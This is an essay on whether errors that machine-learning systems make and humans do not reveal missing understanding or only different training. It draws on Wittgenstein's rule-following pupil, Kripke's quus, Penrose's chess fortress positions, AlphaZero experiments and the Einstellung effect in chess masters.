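# Errors that humans do not make: lack of understanding or different training?

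## The question and the terms it needs

Machine-learning systems are programs that learn a skill from examples or practice, without a programmer writing out the rules. They now outperform people at many tasks, but they also make mistakes that look absurd to anyone who can do the same task. One example comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. A program stronger than any professional loses to an amateur who slowly encircles one of its groups, a plan that a novice would see through.

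In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone collects more examples from the systems of that time. A question-answering program that had beaten the best human trivia players placed Toronto in the United States. Programs that could solve college-level mathematics problems failed to add up seven ones. An image classifier labelled an overturned school bus on a wintry road as a snowplow. We will call such a mistake an *unshared error*, meaning that one kind of learner makes it reliably and competent humans do not make it.

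Many people move straight from an unshared error to a verdict on the machine. Written out, the inference runs like this:

1. The program reliably makes this error at Go.
2. No competent human player would make it.
3. So the program does not understand Go.

The argument is missing a premise. Its premises cover how a program plays and how people play, but not what understanding requires. The conclusion follows only if we add that anything that understands Go must make the kinds of mistakes humans make.

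### The missing premise

That premise is hard to believe. Suppose one person adds on paper and another uses a Japanese abacus, whose upper beads each stand for five. The person using paper will sometimes forget to carry a one. The abacus user will sometimes leave an upper bead out of place and be wrong by exactly five, which would be an odd mistake on paper. They make different mistakes, but nobody would conclude from this that one of them cannot add.

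In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) criticise a view close to the premise, which they call mechanistic chauvinism. This is the view that a language model (a program that learns to predict text) lacks real competence just because it matches human performance by an unfamiliar method. They also use addition as an example. They argue that a model that has learned a general procedure for adding is competent at addition, even if people use a different procedure, but that a model that has memorised a giant table of sums is not, because the table doesn't help it with a new sum. They are discussing successes, whereas the Go inference starts from a failure, but the same point applies. If competence depends on generality, we need to find out how much of the subject an error affects, and comparing the error with human ones does not settle that.

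The claim that no competent human would make a particular error is empirical, but people often make it without looking at data on human performance. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence, and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* applies the charge to critics of neural networks.

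Someone who favors the inference can repair it, though, by basing it on what the error is about instead of on whether humans share it. In Go, a stone or group with no free point beside it is captured, and this rule is central to the game. The defender can then argue that a player who really understood the rule could not ignore an encirclement as it closed over dozens of moves. Humans serve here only as examples of players who understand the rule. This argument is better, but its defender must say what understanding Go consists in and show that the error bears on it.

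### Two readings, and some others

An error that humans do not make could show that the learner lacks understanding of the matter (the *absence reading*) or only that it trained on different examples (the *distribution reading*).

A learner's *training distribution* is the range of situations it encountered while learning and how often it encountered each. People tend to overlook the frequency. A driver who learned in a desert town may have driven in rain only twice, which is poor preparation for a rainy winter. Likewise, a Go program may have seen a certain shape only a handful of times in millions of practice games.

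A test can easily miss this. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) point out that when test questions come from the same distribution as the training examples, success shows that the learner can handle new cases of a familiar kind, but not necessarily unfamiliar ones. Many recent benchmarks therefore include cases chosen from outside that distribution. Chen and colleagues observe that when a system fails on those cases, researchers often treat the failure as one of understanding, which is the absence reading.

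A learner trained on a narrow distribution often picks up a *shortcut*, a cue or rule that gives right answers in training and wrong ones when circumstances change. A pupil whose arithmetic book uses the word "altogether" only in addition problems might learn to add whenever she sees it, and she would get full marks on those problems. But if she were then asked "Tom has nine marbles altogether and four are red; how many are not?", she would answer thirteen. Firestone describes a similar error in machines. Researchers drew the shape of a cat in the texture of elephant skin, and many image classifiers answered "elephant". In ordinary photographs, elephant skin appears on elephants, so a classifier that relies on skin texture will do well on those photographs.

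Both camps can accept the story about the marbles and still disagree about the pupil. One will say that she never understood what the problems were about, and the other that anyone taught from that book would have done the same.

The absence reading and the distribution reading may both be right. Firestone mentions English speakers who cannot follow a Mandarin sentence as a plain case of missing knowledge. Their failure is due entirely to what they heard while growing up, but they still lack knowledge of Mandarin. So tracing an error back to the training examples does not by itself refute the absence reading. The distribution reading holds that the error reflects only a difference in training, and to justify that "only", its defender has to show that the learner's grasp is otherwise sound.

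The two readings also leave out some cases. A learner may have grasped a *deviant rule*, one that agrees with the correct rule on the usual cases but departs from it on others, or it may understand only part of a subject. Chen and colleagues recommend specifying both the system and the target when asking "Does S understand T?", because a system can understand one aspect of a domain and not another. For example, a Go program might have an excellent grasp of openings and the balance of territory but a poor grasp of when an encircled group is in danger, in which case a simple yes or no would not describe its understanding of the game.

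### What understanding might consist in

Alison Hills's "Understanding Why" (2016) treats understanding as a set of abilities, which she calls "cognitive control": explaining why something is so, drawing conclusions from the explanation, and doing the same when the case changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) retells her example of someone who accepts, purely on another person's word, that giving to charity is right because people in great need have a claim on our help, but who sees only dimly how the reason supports the conclusion. This person can repeat the explanation but can do little else with it, and could not say, for example, whether the same reason covers a gift to a rich university. The entry also describes a car mechanic who can make sense of an engine she has never seen because she understands engines.

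On an ability account, coping with changed cases is part of understanding, so the Go error is directly relevant. But a program that outputs only moves explains nothing. It fails Hills's standard however well it plays, unless the standard is limited to abilities that can show up in play. The philosopher Stephen Grimm allows that understanding can be inarticulate.

Some philosophers doubt that these abilities are special. Kareem Khalifa calls them "especially unspecial". Emily Sullivan, in *Understanding: not know-how* (2018), accepts that understanding why involves constructing explanations, drawing conclusions and answering questions, but argues that ordinary knowledge of facts already requires abilities of the same kind. Someone who knows that a traffic light is red, for example, would also have got the colour right had it been green. This dispute makes little difference to how we interpret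 errors, because either way we expect a person who understands to get a fair range of changed cases right.

A more demanding account considers what produces the abilities. Grimm holds that the things we understand are structures whose parts depend on one another, and that understanding one means grasping how a change in one part will, or will not, change the rest. He compares this state of mind to a map of linked variables that changes as their values change. Chen and colleagues, including Grimm, call accounts *model-based* if they define understanding by what is inside a system, such as a map of this kind, and *ability-based* if they define it by the system's performance.

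They bring out the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of past measurements. EQUATION computes the distance from the formula

d = ½ × g × t²

where d is the distance, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. The formula ignores air friction, so on a certain test EQUATION gets 76% of the answers right while LOOK-UP gets 83%. An invented Dr Benchmark awards the deeper understanding to LOOK-UP, on the strength of the score. Dr Decode awards it to EQUATION, which represents how distance depends on time. An ability theorist can side with Dr Decode too, by trying a time that is missing from the table: EQUATION still answers correctly and LOOK-UP fails.

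The example is relevant to unshared errors, though its inventors do not pursue this. EQUATION reliably makes mistakes that LOOK-UP does not, because it ignores air resistance. Counting those mistakes as proof of missing understanding would penalize the better candidate. LOOK-UP's failure on an unlisted time is more damaging, because it shows that its earlier correct answers were stored. How strange an error looks or how often it occurs seems to matter less than what it shows about the source of the correct answers.

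Both kinds of account have problems. A system may have the right inner structure but not use it. Chen and colleagues imagine finding that a person's brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation although the person commonly misapplies it, and they expect us to hesitate to say that this person understands the law. Ability accounts must infer a general ability from a finite set of answers. If EQUATION predicts well in a vacuum, its answers so far fit both the claim that it understands falling objects and the narrower claim that it understands medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. Some philosophers also hold that understanding requires conscious experience, in which case winning or losing a game of Go has no direct bearing on whether a system understands.

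### Competence and performance

Even with an account of understanding, a failure can mislead us about whether someone understands. The linguist Noam Chomsky, in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), separated *competence*, the underlying capacity to do a task, from *performance*, what someone does on a given occasion. Firestone gives the example of native English speakers who say "I swimmed yesterday" or lose track of a sentence with too many clauses inside it. They know the verb's past tense and how clauses fit together, but they make these errors because their attention lapses or they reach the limits of their memory.

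Performance can understate or overstate competence. Millière and Rathkopf give the examples of an anxious student who knows the material but fails the exam and a cheat who passes without knowing it. The anxious student's nerves are an *auxiliary factor*, something outside the competence being tested that can cause failure. So that the distinction doesn't presuppose a human mind, Millière and Rathkopf define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet the standard for a task under ideal conditions. They object that researchers who study language models are quick to suspect that a good score overstates competence but slow to suspect that a bad score understates it.

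An unshared error is reliable by definition, but it can still be a matter of mere performance, as Firestone's discussion of infants shows. Babies drop their favourite toys again and again, as if they had no idea that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists instead showed infants objects that either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, the infants looked measurably longer at the floating ones. Firestone concludes that they knew about gravity all along. That may be a little strong, since a long look is weaker evidence than an answer, but the result is enough to show that we can't infer ignorance from dropped toys.

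The same method can also confirm that a competence is missing. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers do not learn to speak, but their vocal tracts might have been the reason. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases, but far fewer than children with the same experience, and he never acquired the grammar. Because the difference remained when speech was not required, Firestone thinks it is safer to conclude that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

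The phrase "under ideal conditions" needs a limit. With enough idealising, any failure can be treated like the anxious student's, and the absence reading could never be true of anyone. A reasonable limit is that the improved conditions must not change what the learner has learned. Giving a Go program more time to search the same position improves its conditions without changing its training. If it then finds the saving move, it had the competence. If it finds the move only after further training on the positions it used to lose, the win is evidence about the retrained program, and the old one may have lacked the competence.

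## A pupil who continues a number series wrongly

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a teacher who wants a pupil to write out series of numbers on command, starting with 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. The teacher writes some numbers and the pupil copies them, perhaps with the teacher guiding his hand. The pupil then has to go on by himself, and whether further explanation helps depends on how he reacts to it.

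Later come orders of the form "+n". At the order "+2" the pupil writes 0, 2, 4, 6. The exercises and tests go up to 1000, and he does well. Then the teacher asks him to continue beyond 1000, and he writes:

1000, 1004, 1008, 1012

The teacher tells the pupil to look at what he has done, but he sees nothing wrong. When the teacher objects that he should have added two, he answers that he thought this was how he was meant to do it, or he points to the earlier numbers and says that he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples doesn't help, because he got those right. Wittgenstein suggests that the pupil may naturally understand "+2" as we would understand an order to add 2 up to 1000, then 4 up to 2000, then 6 up to 3000. He compares the pupil to someone who responds to pointing by looking from the fingertip back towards the wrist.

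The pupil's mistake is an unshared error, but neither reading of such errors fits it easily. In the story, he may have had the same lessons as everyone else. If the whole class did the same exercises and the others all write 1002, the distribution reading can't explain his mistake by a difference in training. He differs from them in how he took the examples. The absence reading fits better, since he plainly hasn't grasped what the teacher wanted, but it doesn't account for the deviant rule he has grasped and applies without hesitation.

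### Random and systematic mistakes

Wittgenstein leads up to this case with smaller mistakes from the early lessons. One pupil copies the digits in random order, and communication with him stops there. Another makes occasional mistakes in the order, which differs from random copying only in frequency. A third makes a systematic mistake, such as copying every other number or swapping neighbouring numbers to write 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4. Wittgenstein says we are almost tempted to say that this pupil "has understood wrong".

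The temptation to say that the swapping pupil understood wrongly makes sense, because we can say what he is doing and predict that he will write 7 and 6 next. He seems to have learned that the digits come in a fixed order and that each appears once, but he has the order wrong. To say that someone understood wrongly, we need some idea of what he took the lesson to be, and random digits give us none. The newer translation in the bilingual *Philosophische Untersuchungen* has "understood us wrongly", which is closer to the German. The added "us" matters a little, because it describes a failure to catch what the teachers wanted, and a pupil can fail at that without being confused about numbers.

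The teacher can also treat a systematic mistake differently from a random one. Wittgenstein mentions weaning the pupil from it like a bad habit, or accepting his way of copying and teaching ours as a variant of it. For example, the teacher could ask the pupil who swaps each pair of numbers to write his series and then swap each pair back. The teacher can't build on random copying in this way.

Yet Wittgenstein adds that no sharp line separates a random mistake from a systematic one. He later illustrates this with a pupil who copies out a text using a table that pairs each printed letter with a handwritten one. If the pupil always writes b for A and c for B, he is still using the table, but reading one row off. He might instead change his method as he goes, writing n for one A, o for the next and p for the one after that. This is also a rule, though a harder one to spot, and we could keep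 complicating it until no observer would find it.

With enough complicated rules to choose from, we can find one that fits any finite list of mistakes, so "systematic" has to mean something like "fits a rule simple enough for us to notice and use". That is a matter of degree, and it depends partly on the observer. So a teacher who thinks a pupil has misunderstood the rule should predict some new mistakes before settling on that explanation. The pupil who writes 1004 after 1000 should write 2006 after 2000. If he writes 2003 instead, he wasn't following the rule the teacher attributed to him.

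### Many rules for the same answers

What holds for mistakes holds for right answers as well. In another of Wittgenstein's examples, one person writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while a second looks for the law of the series. The second person may hit on the formula

aₙ = n² + n − 1

or notice that the differences are 4, 6, 8, 10. Either way he will expect 41 next. But now take the formula

aₙ = n² + n − 1 + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)(n − 5)

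where c is any number we like. For each n from 1 to 5, one of the brackets is zero, so the added term disappears and the formula gives exactly the five numbers on the page. For n = 6 the added term is 120c, and the next number is 41 + 120c. By choosing c we can make the sixth number anything at all. If we observe more of the series, we only need more brackets.

A test up to 2000 would have exposed the pupil who changes his step at 1000, but not one who changes it at 2000. Wittgenstein asks how far a pupil must continue the series before we may say that he has mastered it, and answers that we can't state a limit. He doubts that it helps to treat understanding as an inner state that produces the right answers and is distinct from them, because the formula we imagine in the pupil's mind can be applied in more than one way. A pupil could have the words "add two" in mind while he writes 1004 after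 1000, so what he does with the formula remains a criterion of whether he understands it.

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke applied the problem to competent adults. Suppose you have only ever added numbers smaller than 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You say 125, but a sceptic tells you that you should have said 5. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that, according to the sceptic, you may have used "plus" in the past for a function called quus.

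x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have done fits both functions. The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, but he claims that, given what you meant by the sign, you should give a different answer. He admits that this is wild and no doubt false, but he wants to know what fact about you makes it false. You could answer that you used "add" to mean putting two heaps of marbles together and counting the result. But you have counted only finitely many heaps, and he will suggest that you used "count" to mean something that agrees with counting only in those cases.

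Plus is simpler than quus, which is a good reason to guess that a person means plus when we know little about them. But the same reasoning would have led us to guess wrong about the pupil, since "add two" was the simplest description of his work up to 1000.

The sceptic's argument can't show that the pupil in particular lacks understanding. If no fact makes it true that you meant plus, none makes it true that the classmates who write 1002 did either, so the pupil is no worse off than they are. Even if the sceptic is wrong, we can't tell from a long record of right answers which rule produced them.

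### Dispositions and mistakes

A natural reply to the sceptic is that what people mean depends also on what they would answer, not just on what they have answered. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it is disposed to shatter. Similarly, before anyone asked you what 68 + 57 is, you were already disposed to say 125, so you meant plus. The pupil was presumably disposed to write 1004 all along, so he took "+2" to mean something else.

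Kripke objects that our dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. A function that agrees with addition on every sum short enough for you to complete, and gives 5 for the rest, fits all your dispositions as well as addition does.

His other objection, which bears more directly on error, is that a complete list of what someone does and would do doesn't show which items are errors. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a speaker who reliably answers 10 to 6 + 5, 11 to 6 + 6 and 12 to 6 + 7. We would like to say that she means addition and makes a systematic mistake. But if she means whatever function her answers follow, she is giving correct values of a slightly different function. *The Rule-Following Considerations* (Boghossian, 1989) gives an everyday example. On a dark enough night, a person who knows what horses are will call some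 horsey-looking cows "horse". If the word means whatever she is disposed to apply it to, then it means "horse or cow", and she was right about the cow.

We might try to identify mistakes by looking at whether people correct them. The speaker who says 10 may change her answer once she counts on her fingers, whereas the pupil stands by 1004, and a teacher would be right to treat them differently. But a readiness to correct oneself is one more disposition, and we would still need a reason to trust the later answer over the earlier one, since people sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one.

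The usual repair is to appeal to ideal conditions, so that what someone means depends only on what she would say in good light, with full attention and as much time and memory as she needs. Her mistake about the cow on the dark night then no longer counts, and her answers to very long sums do. Kripke replies that we have no idea how a person would behave with a brain full of extra matter and a vastly longer life. She might go mad, or start to follow a rule like quus. It doesn't help to stipulate that her new powers let her carry out what she intends by "+", because the theory was supposed to explain what she intends by "+".

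Boghossian thinks the point about our ignorance proves too little. Nobody knows everything that would be true if molecules met the assumptions behind the ideal gas laws, yet we know that the volume of such a gas would vary inversely with the pressure. Likewise, we can know that a traveller who survived a trip to Alpha Centauri would call the horses there "horse". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, however, the finitude problem is that such extended dispositions don't exist, so our ignorance of them is irrelevant.

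Still, Boghossian does not accept every idealisation. A tortoise would overtake a hare if it were much bigger and faster, but that does not mean that any actual tortoise has the ability to do so. We can learn about the actual creature from only some idealisations, and he says that we have no systematic account of which ones. He leaves it to Kripke to show that imagining extra memory is the wrong kind of idealisation.

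Boghossian's own objection concerns mistakes. The theory has to pick out conditions in which people apply a word only to the right things, and it has to do so without mentioning meaning, since "conditions in which she gets it right" would be circular. Boghossian argues that nobody can supply such conditions, because what a person judges depends on what else she believes. For example, someone who is sure that a farm keeps only horses may call a cow a horse in broad daylight. We can add that she must have no false beliefs about the farm, but there is no end to the beliefs that might mislead her, and we can only pick them out by what they are about. He concludes that meaning is real but that we can't reduce it to dispositions.

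### An archer in a gale

A teacher doesn't need that reduction to decide whether a mistake counts against the pupil. The work of Ernest Sosa and John Greco, two philosophers who explain knowledge in terms of ability, is more useful to her. They hold that abilities are relative to conditions. An archer is skilled if she would reliably hit the target in conditions suitable for archery. She can miss in a gale and still be skilled, because the skill doesn't require hitting targets in a gale. The relevant conditions can include the archer's own state, such as whether she is exhausted.

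The pupil's case seems different from the archer's. We can suppose that the pupil is rested, the room is quiet and he has plenty of paper, so that the only change is that the numbers have passed 1000. If we call this a change of conditions and say that he keeps the ability to add two, relative to numbers up to 1000, then we can credit almost anyone with almost any ability. A person who hits the target only from one metre away would be a fine archer relative to one metre, and a child who answers "four" to every sum could add relative to 2 + 2.

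To block this, we have to separate the conditions under which someone performs a task from the cases the task covers. The wind is a condition of the archer's shot, but numbers above 1000 are among the cases "+2" covers, so they don't excuse the pupil's error. More rest and time wouldn't help him, because he would still follow the same rule and write 1004 again.

People decide, to some extent, where the boundary between the two lies. A strong wind excuses an archer's miss at a club that shoots on a sheltered lawn, but the same miss counts against her among hunters who shoot in wind every day on an open coast. *Philosophische Untersuchungen* discusses normal and abnormal cases using the example of weighing a lump of cheese to set its price, which would lose its point if lumps often grew or shrank for no obvious reason. What counts as normal therefore depends on very general facts about how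 things and people behave, and nobody has to rule on it. Arithmetic works similarly. Wittgenstein notes that training brings people to take the same step at the same point when they hear "add 3".

Shared practice establishes that "+2" means writing the number two greater, after 1000 as well as after 10, but it is not what makes 1002 two greater than 1000. If everyone in a community wrote 1004 after 1000, "+2" would mean something else there, and the pupil would be continuing the series correctly.

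Failure outside normal conditions can still show a limit in someone's skill. An archer who can allow for a side wind is more skilled than one who can't, even if nobody expects it of either. Such a failure can also change how we explain earlier successes. If an archer never missed from twenty metres but always missed from twenty-one, we would suspect that she had learned one arm position rather than how to aim, even if no competition used twenty-one metres. Similarly, the pupil's 1004 suggests that he was already following his own rule when he wrote 1000 after 998.

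It only suggests this, because the pupil may have been adding two as we do until something changed. Wittgenstein raises the question with a man who says that he can lift a weight, tries, and fails. The man may have been wrong, or he may have been able to lift it when he spoke but not a moment later. He probably was able to if he pulled a muscle as he bent down, but probably not if he had never lifted anything half as heavy. Wittgenstein expects us to say different things in different cases, and he warns against imagining a complete list of conditions that would guarantee success. So the view that abilities are relative to conditions has the same gap that Boghossian found with the tortoise, because we judge which conditions matter case by case, without a general account.

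The teacher can test the pupil further by putting 1000 marbles in a box, adding two more, and asking him how many there are. If he says 1002, he can add two but has misunderstood the instruction, and she can try using the box to explain "+2". If he says 1004, his problem is more than a misunderstood instruction, and it becomes hard to say that he knows what adding two is. Kripke's sceptic will object that the pupil may mean something odd by "how many", but the sceptic would have to say the same about the rest of the class.

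## Chess errors that only machines make, and errors that only people make

Chess players test programs by setting up positions that people find easy, much as Wittgenstein's teacher could learn more about her pupil by setting him the same task in another form. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose used one such position in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) to argue that computers calculate without understanding.

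### A rook that White should leave alone

*Computer Judgment* (Whittington, 1995), a post to an internet discussion group, reproduces the position. White has a king and eight pawns. The pawns form an unbroken chain from one side of the board to the other, and a black pawn stands directly in front of each, so none can advance. Black also has two rooks and a bishop, which would normally win easily, but they are stuck on the far side of the chain. White can draw by moving the king back and forth behind the pawns.

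A white pawn can take one of the black rooks. Deep Thought, the forerunner of the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, played White and took the rook. The capture moved a pawn out of the chain and freed the black pawn in front of it, and the program lost. According to the post, even a beginner would have kept the draw.

Penrose argues that Deep Thought worked through moves without understanding the position. The *Plus* (2001) review *Shadows of the Mind* explains that the program lacked the larger-scale concept of a pawn barrier. The review essay *Penrose's Triangles* reports that in lectures in 1995 Penrose distinguished thinking from computation using two chess problems that had defeated Deep Thought but were easy for mediocre players. His argument is better than just pointing out that the error is strange, because he names the concept he thinks the program lacked.

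### How a search misjudges a wall

A program like Deep Thought tries each of White's legal moves, then each of Black's replies, and so on until it reaches a certain depth, its horizon. It then scores the positions at that depth. The simplest score is White's material minus Black's, counting 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Finally, the program works backwards, assuming that White always chooses the move with the highest score and Black the move with the lowest. Real programs score other features too, but material usually outweighs them.

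In Penrose's position the pawns cancel out, which leaves White behind by two rooks and a bishop:

−5 − 5 − 3 = −13

If White moves the king, Black can move the rook to safety and the score stays at −13. If White takes the rook, the score rises to −8 and stays near there until Black's pieces get through the gap. If that happens beyond the program's search horizon, the program compares −8 with −13 and takes the rook.

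The search is too short to reach the consequences of the capture, and the count gives −13 to a drawn position, which should score 0. Correcting either fault would have prevented the capture. If the search had reached the point where Black makes a new queen, the program would have rejected the capture, even with this crude count. It would also have rejected it after a very short search if it had scored the closed position at 0, because 0 is better than −8.

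A program needs a much deeper search to score the wall correctly than to reject the rook. While the wall stays closed, the game may end only when a player claims a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. That is a hundred half-moves away, and even with only five legal moves at each turn, there would be 5¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁷⁰, ways to get there. Programs skip most of this work by discarding poor lines and reusing earlier results, but they usually still stop far short of the hundredth half-move.

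### The puzzle of 2017

In 2017 Penrose devised another puzzle. White has a king and four pawns against Black's queen, two rooks, three bishops and five pawns, a deficit of 29 points. Futility Closet's *Black and White* (2020) reports his explanation that a computer predicts a black win from the number of pieces, while a person soon sees that this is wrong.

A person can work out in a few steps that White draws. Black's king, queen, rooks and pawns are jammed together at one side of the board and can't move. Only the three bishops can, and all of them are on dark squares, which a bishop can never leave. They can't attack White's pawns, which are on light squares, or White's king if it stays on light squares. This remains true however many moves the bishops make. Once again White must refuse a free rook. Two of White's pawns could take one, but either capture would let the trapped pieces out.

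The Penrose Institute, which published the puzzle, claimed that the three bishops force a computer into a massive search, according to ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness*. The institute's leader, James Tagg, said that even a supercomputer could not do all the calculations. That is plausible for a program that can only try moves. But a contributor to *Penrose Puzzle*, a computer-chess forum thread, points out that a program could first check which pieces block which. It would find that only the bishops can move and could then treat the position as three bishops against a king. The bishops have 26 free dark squares, which allow 2,600 arrangements. The contributor estimates that a computer could work out the result of every arrangement in about a tenth of a second.

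ChessBase also reports that Fritz 13, a commercial chess program, scores the position as a draw within seconds if two of the bishops are missing. Removing them both leaves fewer positions to search and reduces Black's lead in material, so the test doesn't show which change helped. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tried more variants in *Diversifying AI*, using a web version of the program Stockfish running below full strength. Stockfish scored the position correctly with one bishop but not with two. It was also right with one bishop and three extra black pawns, which together count for as much as two bishops, but wrong with a fourth extra pawn. Both the material and the number of freely moving pieces seem to matter, though these positions are too few to show how much.

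A program can score a position wrongly and still play the right moves. Dann Corbit, another contributor to the forum thread, expects every strong program to misjudge the 2017 position and still draw it. A user in a physics forum thread, *Can you solve Penrose's chess problem and win a bonus prize?*, reports that a fifteen-year-old program played it correctly while scoring it at 22 points in Black's favour. ChessBase's *Computer chess history* describes a computer that scored a different drawn position as lost and then defended it perfectly. These reports are informal, but they fit the account of search above, since a modern program can search far enough to reject the bad captures without coming close to the fifty-move rule.

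This makes the later error harder to interpret than Deep Thought's. If a person held the draw while insisting her position was lost, we would probably say she knew how to defend it but not why the defence worked.

### AlphaZero's practice games

Google DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero has no built-in count of material. It plays against itself to train a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the result, and this network guides its search. In ordinary games the side with much less material nearly always loses, so a program could easily learn to use material as a shortcut for estimating the result.

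Zahavy and colleagues tested AlphaZero on 53 positions, including the 2017 puzzle, a similar position by Penrose, variants of both, and other blocked positions. The program estimated the result on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 0.25 of the true result. A version with a short training run solved about 4%. The researchers then trained another version that started half of its practice games from puzzle positions, without giving it the solutions, and it solved 96%.

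That is good evidence for the distribution reading. People had composed these puzzles to trick computers, and positions like them are unlikely to have come up in AlphaZero's games against itself. When the puzzles did come up, the same learning method produced the right scores.

The researchers also tested whether the training generalized to other positions. When they trained the program on 36 of the positions and tested it on the other 17, chosen at random, it got 15 right. But a random split can put variants of the same position in both sets. When they held out the 2017 puzzle with all its variants and trained on the other 36 positions, the program got only 2 of 17. It had apparently learned how games go in particular structures, but not that a position is drawn when neither side can break through. This result is a reason to doubt Zahavy and colleagues' claim that the accurate scores after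 training demonstrate understanding. It doesn't show that AlphaZero could never learn the general idea, since 36 positions may be too few.

More search time did not help AlphaZero much. A version that trained for about a week instead of a day solved 41% of the set with a million simulated lines of play per position and 45% with a hundred million. Stockfish 15 gained more, going from 42% with two minutes per position to 57% with twenty. The best program in the comparison, at 58%, was Crystal, a version of Stockfish with added code for detecting fortresses (positions that the weaker side can defend indefinitely).

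Zahavy and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a team of AlphaZero players, trained to play differently from one another, would do better than a single player. The team of ten scored 55% when a correct answer from any member counted, and 50% when the program had to choose one member's answer without knowing the solution. At least one member solved each of Penrose's two positions. In 2023, programs could therefore handle the famous examples, but they still misjudged many blocked positions.

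### What a later success would refute

If a program scored every blocked position correctly, Penrose would lose his example but not his main argument, which doesn't depend on chess. *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (Chalmers, 1995) explains that Penrose's book argues from Gödel's theorem that human thought is not computation. Gödel proved that any consistent system of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. Penrose argues that mathematicians can see the truth of such a statement for any rules we might suppose them to follow, so their thinking follows no such rules.

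Taken alone, the chess example supports much less, because it concerns only one program. Deep Thought plausibly lacked the concept of a barrier, since nothing in a material count corresponds to one. To reach a conclusion about all computation, we would need a reason to think that no program could represent a barrier, and the blocking check from the forum suggests that a program could. Zahavy and colleagues likewise find nothing uncomputable in the puzzles. They think the puzzles are hard because the positions are unfamiliar and the right lines are hard to discover in practice games.

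Penrose might reply that a program written to test for blocked positions only borrows its programmer's understanding. An essay in The New York Review of Books from Deep Thought's time distinguishes between producing the same answer as a grandmaster and producing it in the same way. But if the way a program works can disqualify its right answers, then capturing the rook was never the real evidence that Deep Thought lacked understanding, because Penrose would have had the same complaint if it had moved its king.

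### A mate that masters miss

People also make chess errors that programs avoid. In *Inflexibility of experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) showed 34 strong players a position in which White could force checkmate in two ways, and asked for the shortest. The players had unlimited time and thought aloud. One way was the five-move smothered mate, a pattern that young players learn early. White gives up the queen to lure a black rook onto the king's last escape square, and a knight then mates the king, which is hemmed in by its own pieces. The other mate was less familiar and took three moves.

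Every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. All the grandmasters found the three-move mate, but most of the masters and all the candidate masters (strong players one grade below master) did not. The players who missed it typically searched for another eight or nine seconds and then said the smothered mate was the shortest.

The researchers then moved one black bishop, which ruled out the smothered mate but left the shorter one. All 23 players who had missed the short mate now found it. Weaker players, who saw only this second version, served as a comparison.

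| Skill level | Players | Found the short mate with both available | Found it with the smothered mate ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 6 | 100% | not tested |
| International master | 6 | 50% | 100% of those who had missed it |
| Master | 11 | 18% | 100% of those who had missed it |
| Candidate master | 11 | 0% | 100% of those who had missed it |
| Class A | 8 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 8 | not tested | 13% |
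| Class C (average) | 8 | not tested | 0% |

When the smothered mate was available, international masters did about as well as class A players did without it, and masters did about as well as class B players. The gap is roughly 600 rating points, at which the weaker player would almost never win a game. Psychologists call this the Einstellung (mental set) effect. Bilalić and colleagues suggest that players retrieve the shorter mate more slowly because they have seen it less often, which would be an effect of the training distribution.

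A chess program would not make this mistake. The short mate ends on the fifth half-move and the smothered mate on the ninth, so a program that searches all shorter lines before longer ones finds the short mate first. With thirty legal moves at each turn, there are about 24 million lines of five half-moves, which a modern computer can search very quickly.

The masters reliably miss a mate that any program would find, and we would say that they know both patterns but the familiar one got in the way. Penrose's reasoning would instead imply that they do not understand checkmate, which nobody would accept. If masters can make this kind of error and still understand checkmate, then Deep Thought's error can't prove a lack of understanding just because people don't make it.

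The masters' mistake was arguably harmless, since they still had a forced win, whereas Deep Thought threw away a draw. In partial support of this distinction, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) found in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* that all the experts avoided the familiar move when it was a blunder. But the effect also occurs when players are not choosing between two wins. In another experiment, Bilalić and colleagues asked for the best move in four positions where a familiar move gained an advantage and a less familiar one gained more. Candidate masters found the better move 35% of the time and masters 69%.

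Their last experiment is closer to the machine cases. Twelve specialists in one opening solved a position where a standard plan worked, then one where a bishop stood on a different square and the plan failed. In a third position the bishop was still on that square, but a knight had moved too, and the plan worked again. Eight of the twelve, including one of the five grandmasters, failed to choose it. They seem to have taken a shortcut, treating the bishop's square as a sign that the plan would fail.

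Experts also underestimate these errors. Bilalić and colleagues showed twelve experts both mates from the first experiment and asked how many players would find the short one. The experts guessed that 59% of candidate masters would find it, but none did. One expert said that no master would miss it. Anyone who claims that no competent human would make a certain mistake could be wrong in the same way.

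### Recovering from the error

The best reply to the argument from symmetry is that people recover when someone points out their mistake. A master who is shown the short mate will understand at once why it works. Telling Deep Thought that the pawns formed a barrier would not have helped, because it had no way to use the information.

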